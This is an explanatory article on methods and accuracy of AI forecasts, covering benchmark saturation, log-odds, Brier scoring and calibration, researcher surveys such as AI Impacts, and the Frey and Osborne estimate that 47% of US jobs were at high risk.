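# Forecasts of AI progress and of its effects on jobs and society: methods and accuracy

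## What AI forecasts predict and how they are scored

Forecasts of AI progress predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and what it will change. Researchers have made them since the 1950s, and economists, competitive forecasters and the heads of AI companies now make them too. Governments, employers and students make plans that depend on how AI develops. The systems being forecast are now mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text, and agents, which are language models that operate a computer to carry out a task in many steps.

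A prediction about AI may concern inputs, capabilities or effects. Inputs are the money, chips and, above all, compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system) that companies put in. Capabilities are what the finished system can do. Forecasters usually express them as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems from different dates. Effects are what happens once people have the system, such as revenue, adoption, jobs gained or lost, and economic growth. The three are only loosely linked. Extra compute increases capability when the algorithms use it well, and a capable system changes little until people pay for it and reorganize some work around it.

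The same person can be right about AI's capabilities and badly wrong about its effects. The AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI later compared their answers with events. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems where human experts' performance is scored as 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The respondents were less accurate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

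Part of that miss came from an outdated revenue figure. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, however, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

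### Benchmarks, saturation and log-odds

Revenue in 2025 exceeded the forecasts, but the more common complaint is that test scores improve faster than other measures of AI progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty according to what earlier AI could do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. AI companies sometimes train their models for the test. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can do the test than that it can do the job the test resembles.

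A benchmark also becomes less useful when the best systems score close to the maximum, because their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. The maximum may be below 100% because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that probably 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, are faulty, so a flawless programmer might top out somewhere above 90%.

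A benchmark measures ability less precisely as it nears saturation, the point at which models can do almost all of its tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a nearly saturated set of software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR uses the set to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set held only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Forecasts of 10 hours and 60 hours would both have been consistent with that result. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities were also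 getting harder to measure.

Percentages near the ends of the scale mislead for a separate, purely arithmetical reason. A rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 50% to 52% are both two percentage points. The first doubles the number of tasks a system can do, and the second adds one twenty-fifth. Log-odds put the two on a fairer footing. Divide the success rate p by the failure rate 1 − p, and take the natural logarithm:

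log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds from −3.89 to −3.18, a gain of 0.71. Going from 50% to 52% raises them by 0.08, so the first improvement is about nine times as large by this measure. The scale is symmetrical, so going from 96% to 98% also adds 0.71, which makes sense because the system then fails half as often.

When a system improves steadily in log-odds, its percentage score follows an S-curve that is almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again. People who look only at the percentages tend to see no progress at 2% and a plateau at 95%. On FrontierMath, the best score stood at 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%, and it reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The two gains are similar in percentage points (22 and 17) but not in log-odds (2.7 and 0.8), so most of the log-odds gain came from a single model, before the forecast year had properly begun.

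Converting scores to log-odds doesn't fix a bad measurement, though. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more correct answers, which may be luck. Near the top of the scale, faulty questions can keep the score from rising even as the system improves.

### Thresholds: HLMI and AGI

Many of the best-known forecasts concern a threshold rather than a score, and definitions of the threshold vary. Surveys of researchers often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a demanding threshold because "every task" seems to include physical work, which would require good, cheap robots. Even so, half of the AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

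Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something less than HLMI, but it has no agreed definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, since computer work is only one part of them. By that definition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. It would still be far from HLMI if it could not also do physical jobs, such as mending a roof for less than a roofer charges. Two people who predict AGI in 2028 and 2045 may therefore differ only in how they define it. Even when the definition is fixed, survey answers change with the phrasing of the question.

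As of December 2026, AI systems can do some work at or beyond the limit of human ability but still fall short on ordinary office tasks. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Agents at OpenAI, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes 2026, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*). But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, none met Epoch's standard for employees.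 METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

### Exposure and displacement

In forecasts about jobs, exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because the technology does the work. Newspapers often report exposure as if it were displacement.

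Suppose AI can halve the time an accountant spends on 60% of the work. The job is then 60% exposed, and the same accounts take 70% of the hours they did before. If the firm has no more clients than before, it needs fewer accountants. If lower prices bring in 43% more work, it needs the same number, and if they bring in more than that, it hires. Exposure is 60% in all these cases. To predict displacement, a forecaster must also make assumptions about demand, prices and how firms behave, and an error in any of them can make the forecast wrong even if it was right about the technology.

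### Resolution

Someone has to determine what happened before a forecast can be scored. Forecasters call this resolution, and they try to write down the criteria in advance. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Carlini (2024) complains that confident people usually avoid statements that could be resolved. They will say that AI can never reason, which nothing could refute, rather than make a claim that a single match could refute, such as that AI will never beat a human at Go.

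Forecasts can be hard to score even when the criteria are good. One question in the AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk that its models could persuade people on a dangerous scale. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The RE-Bench result rests on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and on five of the benchmark's seven problems; other, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch AI revised a result on a computer-use benchmark from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. These problems don't invalidate the comparison, but a forecast error of two or three points may be smaller than the uncertainty in the result itself.

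### What a median date commits a forecaster to

Questions about when something will happen cause the most confusion. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project distinguishes two summaries that readers often confuse: the modal year, which is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely for the event, and the median date, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The mode can come well before the median, because a forecaster may think the event is most likely to happen soon but still spread much of the probability over many later years.

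A forecaster's median date alone doesn't show how much an early arrival should count against the forecast. That depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the milestone arriving by then. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2040 and gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and the milestone arrives in 2030. The ten-year gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because things with a 30% chance happen quite often. But if a rival had given 60% for the same date, the evidence would favour the rival by two to one. If the first forecaster had given only 1%, with the same median of 2040, the early arrival would count heavily against the forecast.

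Several milestones give more evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than one does, provided that the critic also counts those that have not happened. In 2030, any milestone with a median forecast of 2040 that has already happened will have come early, so counting only those would make the forecasts look too late. A fair test compares the number of milestones reached by 2030 with the probabilities given for that date. If a forecaster gave ten independent milestones a 30% chance each and eight happened, that would be very strong evidence that the forecaster expects things too late, because eight or more would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the 30% probabilities were right.

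### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time.

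Three questions in the AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models during 2025, and all three resolved "yes". The table compares the median forecast with an uninformed guess of 50% on every question.

| Would OpenAI raise its rating for... | Median forecast | Squared error | Second forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (low to medium) | 60% | 0.160 | 50% | 0.250 |
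| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (medium to high) | 30% | 0.490 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Model autonomy (low to medium) | 65% | 0.123 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Brier score (average) | | 0.258 | | 0.250 |

The median forecast was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions, but it scored slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have. The score squares each error, so large errors count heavily, and the two correct forecasts were too close to 50% to make up for the large error on the third. Three questions about one company are far too few to judge any forecaster's accuracy.

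The main virtue of the Brier score, on which lower is better, is that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.30 by claiming 100%, and 0.25 by saying 50%. The score's main weakness is that it barely separates forecasts of rare events. If a catastrophe happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and a person who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the first thought it ten times as likely.

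### Calibration and overconfidence

To get a low Brier score, a forecaster needs to know the subject and to judge accurately how much they know. The second skill is called calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Similarly, a 90% interval is a range that the forecaster is 90% sure contains the answer, so over many questions, about nine in ten of these intervals should contain it.

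In late 2024, Carlini asked readers of a personal website about thirty questions on the future of AI, half asking for a probability and half for a 90% interval. One asked what percentage of the other participants in a recognised programming contest the best AI system would beat by 2027. Respondents who were unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but the intervals they gave were so narrow and scattered that no possible result would fall inside more than half of them. Carlini (2025) therefore concluded that respondents were overconfident before the result was known.

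That might be bad luck on a single question, but Carlini saw similarly narrow ranges on all the questions. If at most 50% of respondents' ranges contain the answer to one question, every range on four other questions would have to contain the answer to bring the average back to 90%. People who expected very little from AI gave ranges as narrow as those of people who expected the end of employment. Some put the top of their range below the halfway mark, a level that Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 had probably passed before they answered. The respondents were volunteers from one website's readership, so the results don't show how overconfident people are in general.

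Scores can also make forecasters look better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that contests may reward gambling. In its example, a forecaster in 2023 answers questions about American politics in 2025, and the presidential election looks like an even bet. Suppose that every answer depends on who wins. An honest forecaster gives a probability of 50% on each question and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a winner, answers every question as if that result were certain, and has an even chance of scoring a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The gambler's average score is worse, at 0.5, but the gambler has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster.

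Results on different AI questions tend to rise together in a year of fast progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite strongly correlated across models. Accurate forecasts on most of them are therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same number of accurate forecasts on unrelated questions, because a forecaster who correctly expected a fast year would look good on nearly all of them.

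## Expert predictions and surveys of AI researchers, 1957 to 2024

The first forecasts of AI came from the people building it. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write some of the earliest AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both happened about forty years later. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

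Predictions of general intelligence were less accurate. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the falling price of computing, expected a supercomputer to match the processing power of the human brain by 2010 and a personal computer to do so by 2030.

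People remember these predictions partly because they were bold, which makes them poor evidence of what most researchers thought. In 1972 Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level. The choices ranged from five years to more than fifty, and almost nobody chose ten years or less. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Few people would say that ChatGPT had adult human intelligence, but the median answer was still decades closer than the prediction in *Life* two years earlier.

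### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to assess predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To*. They started with 257 published statements about the future of AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single median date and counted the years from the statement to that date.

More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. This looks suspicious because accurate predictions would give shorter waits as the event approached. If human-level AI were due in 2030, the right answer would have been 60 years in 1970 and 20 years in 2010. A date about 20 years away is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody will check it soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested an old joke about the field, that people predict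 AI will arrive just in time to save their lives, and found no support for it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. An expert who argued from a model would have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts' opinions could have counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

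BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, a news report on a later survey, repeats the finding despite the correction. It cites 2012 research as showing that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. Even without the error, the comparison could not have shown this, because it measured whether the two groups gave similar dates, and most of those dates were still in the future.

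The clustering remains, but the 95 predictions came from people who chose to publish a date. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write an article about it. Enthusiasts for general AI also tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, so the result depends on who is in the collection.

A survey can reduce this problem by choosing a group first and then asking everyone in it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups this way, including the field's most-cited authors and the people at a conference on general AI. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, an easier standard than in later surveys, where HLMI had to cover every task. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and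 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking almost the same questions each time. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four conferences and journals and wrote to about 20,000 people. The table shows the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of HLMI and of machines being able to do every occupation.

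| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The usual objection is the low response rate. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened the survey, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to answer. Surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of around 10%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social effects of very advanced AI a great deal of thought, so campaigners can't have made up much of the sample.

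AI Impacts found a response bias that probably made its published dates, including 2047 for HLMI, slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

The change from 2060 to 2047 got most of the attention. The date had moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 in a single year. ChatGPT is an obvious explanation. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) ran from June to August, a few months before ChatGPT came out. By the next survey, in October 2023, respondents had seen both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider choice of conferences doesn't seem to have mattered, since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that it had no notable effect on opinion.

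But researchers changed their forecasts for particular abilities much less. Both surveys included the same 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, these dates should have moved much earlier too. The large shift was in the date of the most distant and least concrete milestone, for which respondents have little evidence and a change of mood in the field may strongly affect their answers.

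The 2047 figure then stayed in use for nearly three years. AI Impacts asked the questions again in December 2024 and got 1,580 replies, but it didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the median of the most recent large survey, though the answers behind that number were two and a half years old.

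### How the answers become one date

Nobody in the 2023 survey had to agree with "2047". The year comes out of a calculation, and other reasonable calculations give other years.

Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them got fixed probabilities: in how many years would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? The others got fixed years, and said how likely HLMI was within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the cumulative gamma distribution:

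F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and the term in front of the integral makes the total probability equal 1. Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's curves, year by year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 11.9 fits the later two answers well, giving 50% at 20 years and 92% at 50, but it gives 21% at 10 years, about twice the researcher's answer. A different family of curves might fit the early answer better and a later one worse. The choice of curve matters most for near-term forecasts, such as the 2023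 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Imagine five researchers who put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 2%, 10%, 30%, 90% and 98%. The mean is 46%, so a report could say that experts think it about as likely as not, even though none of the five holds a view near 50%. The median is 30%. People who are almost certain have a lot of influence on the mean, while the median ignores how certain they are. Both are valid, but they measure different things. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats both the fitting and the averaging as matters of judgement.

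The phrasing of the question has a larger effect than either. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. AI Impacts weights the two versions equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate. It found the same effect in 2016. The median respondent said 40 years when asked when HLMI would have an even chance, but those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

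The 17-year gap between the two phrasings is wider than the 13-year shift between surveys. Phrasing doesn't explain the shift, though, because AI Impacts combined the two phrasings in both years. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### Tasks and occupations

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be about the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and in the other two surveys the gap was also more than sixty years. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had similar opinions.

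Grace and colleagues do not know why forecasts differed between the two questions, but they suggest several possible reasons. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption when answering the HLMI question, but not when answering the occupation question. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have predicted when employers would actually replace everyone, although the instructions for both questions were to consider only what was feasible.

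The order of the questions seems to me a plausible explanation for the 69-year gap, because the other results suggest that respondents' views were not firm. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to give dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just thought about a hard case, while those who answered about HLMI had only the abstract phrase "every task". Expected disruption is a weaker explanation, because it would take a great deal of disruption to cause a 69-year delay.

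Adamczewski's summary pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations and reports the median respondent. For the 2023 survey, it gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published headline was a 50% chance by 2047. Both come from the same replies, so anyone who quotes a date from these surveys should say which question it answers and how the analyst combined the answers.

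### Scoring the 2016 survey

The forecasts for HLMI can't be scored yet, but many of those for narrow tasks can. Levermore (2023) judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The 2016 respondents had forecast when a leading laboratory could do each task within a year if it tried, so Levermore allowed a year for the work and compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

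The experts' forecasts were well calibrated for forecasts made before large language models existed. Their probabilities implied that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be done, and Levermore counted 10, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because some of the judgements were close. Four of the eight tasks that the experts had given at least an even chance had been done, as had six of the 24 they thought less likely.

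The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that they would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Up to early 2023, then, they had no general tendency to expect progress too early or too late.

The experts were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts' forecasts. Levermore's method probably made their score 5% to 10% higher, and so slightly worse, because it rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. Their order was still better than a random one, since the score rose to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks.

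Researchers in 2016 didn't expect progress in language to be as fast as it was. The six tasks that came early included transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions, all with a median forecast of ten years. The four that came late were folding laundry and three computer games: StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice. The researchers had just watched a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and they seem to have expected similar progress in other games.

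Levermore doubted that the result shows much about longer forecasts. Someone who is well calibrated about the next five years can still be badly calibrated about the next thirty. Some verdicts also depend on the survey's exact wording. DeepMind's AlphaStar was beating 99.8% of ranked StarCraft players by 2019, but the survey question was about a program that could match the best players while seeing only the screen.

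### Mathematics

Later results have shown the experts' forecasts to be less accurate, at least in mathematics. The table compares the year in which respondents expected AI to have an even chance of success with the year it succeeded.

| Task | Survey | Even chance by | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Beat the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2016 | 2051 | 2025 |
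| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 at the latest |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 |

The essay forecast was about right. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after Levermore's check, and it got the top grade on the American history exam that high-school students take for college credit. The forecast for the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, was 26 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 respondents had given this only a 10% chance of happening by 2031.

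The last row is the strongest test because the researchers answered so recently, in December 2024, when they had already seen OpenAI's first models that reason at length before answering. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2024. Respondents in 2023 had given an earlier median date, 2050.

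AI reached this milestone less than two years after the survey, while the respondents' median forecast was 29 years. In September 2026 OpenAI published what seems to be a solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd noted in October that nobody had formally validated it yet and that doing so could take several years, but that AI had already solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, settled a Millennium problem.

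Other forecasts from the period suggest that few people gave 2026 much of a chance, although the median date doesn't show how unlikely the respondents thought it was. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is an easier target with a deadline fourteen years later. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%.

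Todd explains that a hard exercise with a known answer seemed very different from a problem nobody had solved. AI was improving quickly at the exercises, but Todd expected a larger gap between them and research that needs a new idea. The AI Impacts respondents may have thought the same about their own kind of work. In 2023, when they named occupations likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, compared with 49 for management.

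Even so, the mathematical results came within a few months of each other and from similar models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to hundreds of small ones. They also provide little evidence about robotics or other work where success takes a long time to check.

The 2047 date for HLMI depends on the last task that machines learn to do, and proving theorems was evidently not going to be the last, so the respondents' error in mathematics doesn't refute that date. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so they would have expected it not to exist in December 2026. Their error in mathematics is still a reason to trust their other long-range dates less, especially for work that a computer can check.

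## The 2013 estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk

In 2013 two Oxford academics, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, studied which existing jobs machines could take over. *The Future of Employment* put 47% of American employment in occupations at high risk of "computerisation". Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted more than 4,100 citations of the paper by August 2019, and listed studies that had applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities to countries from Finland to South Africa.

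### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. It had usable data on 702 occupations, which covered 97% of jobs. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The 37 labelled 1 included accountants, cashiers and taxi drivers, and the 33 labelled 0 included surgeons, lawyers and waiters.

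To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, they needed measurements that existed for all 702. They argued that three abilities would remain hard to automate, and called these bottlenecks. Nine O\*NET ratings stood for them:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped positions
- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
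- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A program called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a hidden score, f, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. For two occupations with ratings x and x′, the assumed similarity shrinks as the ratings move apart:

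k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s sets how widely the scores can vary, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The classifier turns the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The score is therefore the log-odds that the occupation is automatable. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a score near 0, which means a probability near 50%.

The workshop had not labelled bookkeeping clerks, for example, but it had labelled file clerks, data entry keyers and credit checkers as automatable, and bookkeeping presumably needs about as little originality and persuasion as those jobs. The classifier gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of being automatable, which corresponds to a score of about 3.9. Frey and Osborne classed any occupation above 0.7 as high risk, so they counted every bookkeeping clerk in the country as high risk. The high-risk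 occupations together made up 47% of employment. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk (below 0.3).

The classifier's results could also differ from the labels assigned at the workshop. Waiters were labelled 0, or not automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.94, so they count towards the 47%. Seven of the 37 occupations labelled automatable, including surveyors and bus drivers, fell below the cut-off. Frey and Osborne regarded this as a way to correct mistaken labels, which is reasonable in principle, but the labelled occupations were the ones they had been most confident about.

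They trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. So the labels followed a pattern that could be predicted from the nine ratings. The test can't show whether the labels were right, because it scored the classifier against those same labels.

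Coelli and Borland think that many of them were wrong. An accountant's listed tasks include interviewing staff and designing record-keeping systems, which software in 2013 could hardly do. The phrase "given enough data" also left out the work of collecting the data, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. They also found that high-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, with average ratings of 36 and 22, even though dexterity was meant to be an obstacle to automation. If it were a true bottleneck, a job that needed a lot of it should have been low-risk for that reason alone.

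The cut-off of 0.7 was also arbitrary. Excluding the self-employed, Coelli and Borland calculated that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, and one of 0.9 would have put 31%.

### The claim and the headline

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually replace. Their calculation left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and covered only jobs that existed in 2010. The "decade or two" did not come from their model, which used no dates. Participants in the workshop had considered the equipment available at the time.

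Many readers took the estimate as a forecast of job losses. Benanav (2023), in *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, described it as a claim that 47% of jobs "would disappear to automation within one to two decades". Fortune (2023) said it laid the foundation for today's fear of AI's effects on society.

The paper's wording encouraged this reading. It suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, on which high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". It predicted two waves of automation, the first in transport, offices and factories, and the second after a lull, once engineers had overcome the remaining bottlenecks. Its evidence for two waves was that most occupations had probabilities near 0 or 1. Coelli and Borland point out that a classifier of this kind, trained on a nearly even split of yes and no labels, would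 tend to produce that pattern anyway.

### Why counting by task gave 9%

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation, although people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to estimate the risk for each worker instead. In an earlier American survey, only 24% of bookkeeping clerks could do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Only 4% of retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had rated at 0.92, could do so.

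Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an international survey in which workers report what they do at work. For American respondents, the survey recorded only broad occupational groups, each containing many of the 702 occupations, so they gave each worker several candidate probabilities from the 2013 paper. They fitted a regression that predicted the probability from the worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They gave more weight to the candidates closest to the prediction, fitted the regression again, and repeated this until the weights settled. They then applied the fitted relationship to workers in the other countries.

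With the same 70% cut-off, they found that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

The new figure still depended on the workshop's 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues took their probabilities from the 2013 paper. But far fewer workers now had a probability near 0 or 1, and the number of workers above 70% depends heavily on how the probabilities are distributed.

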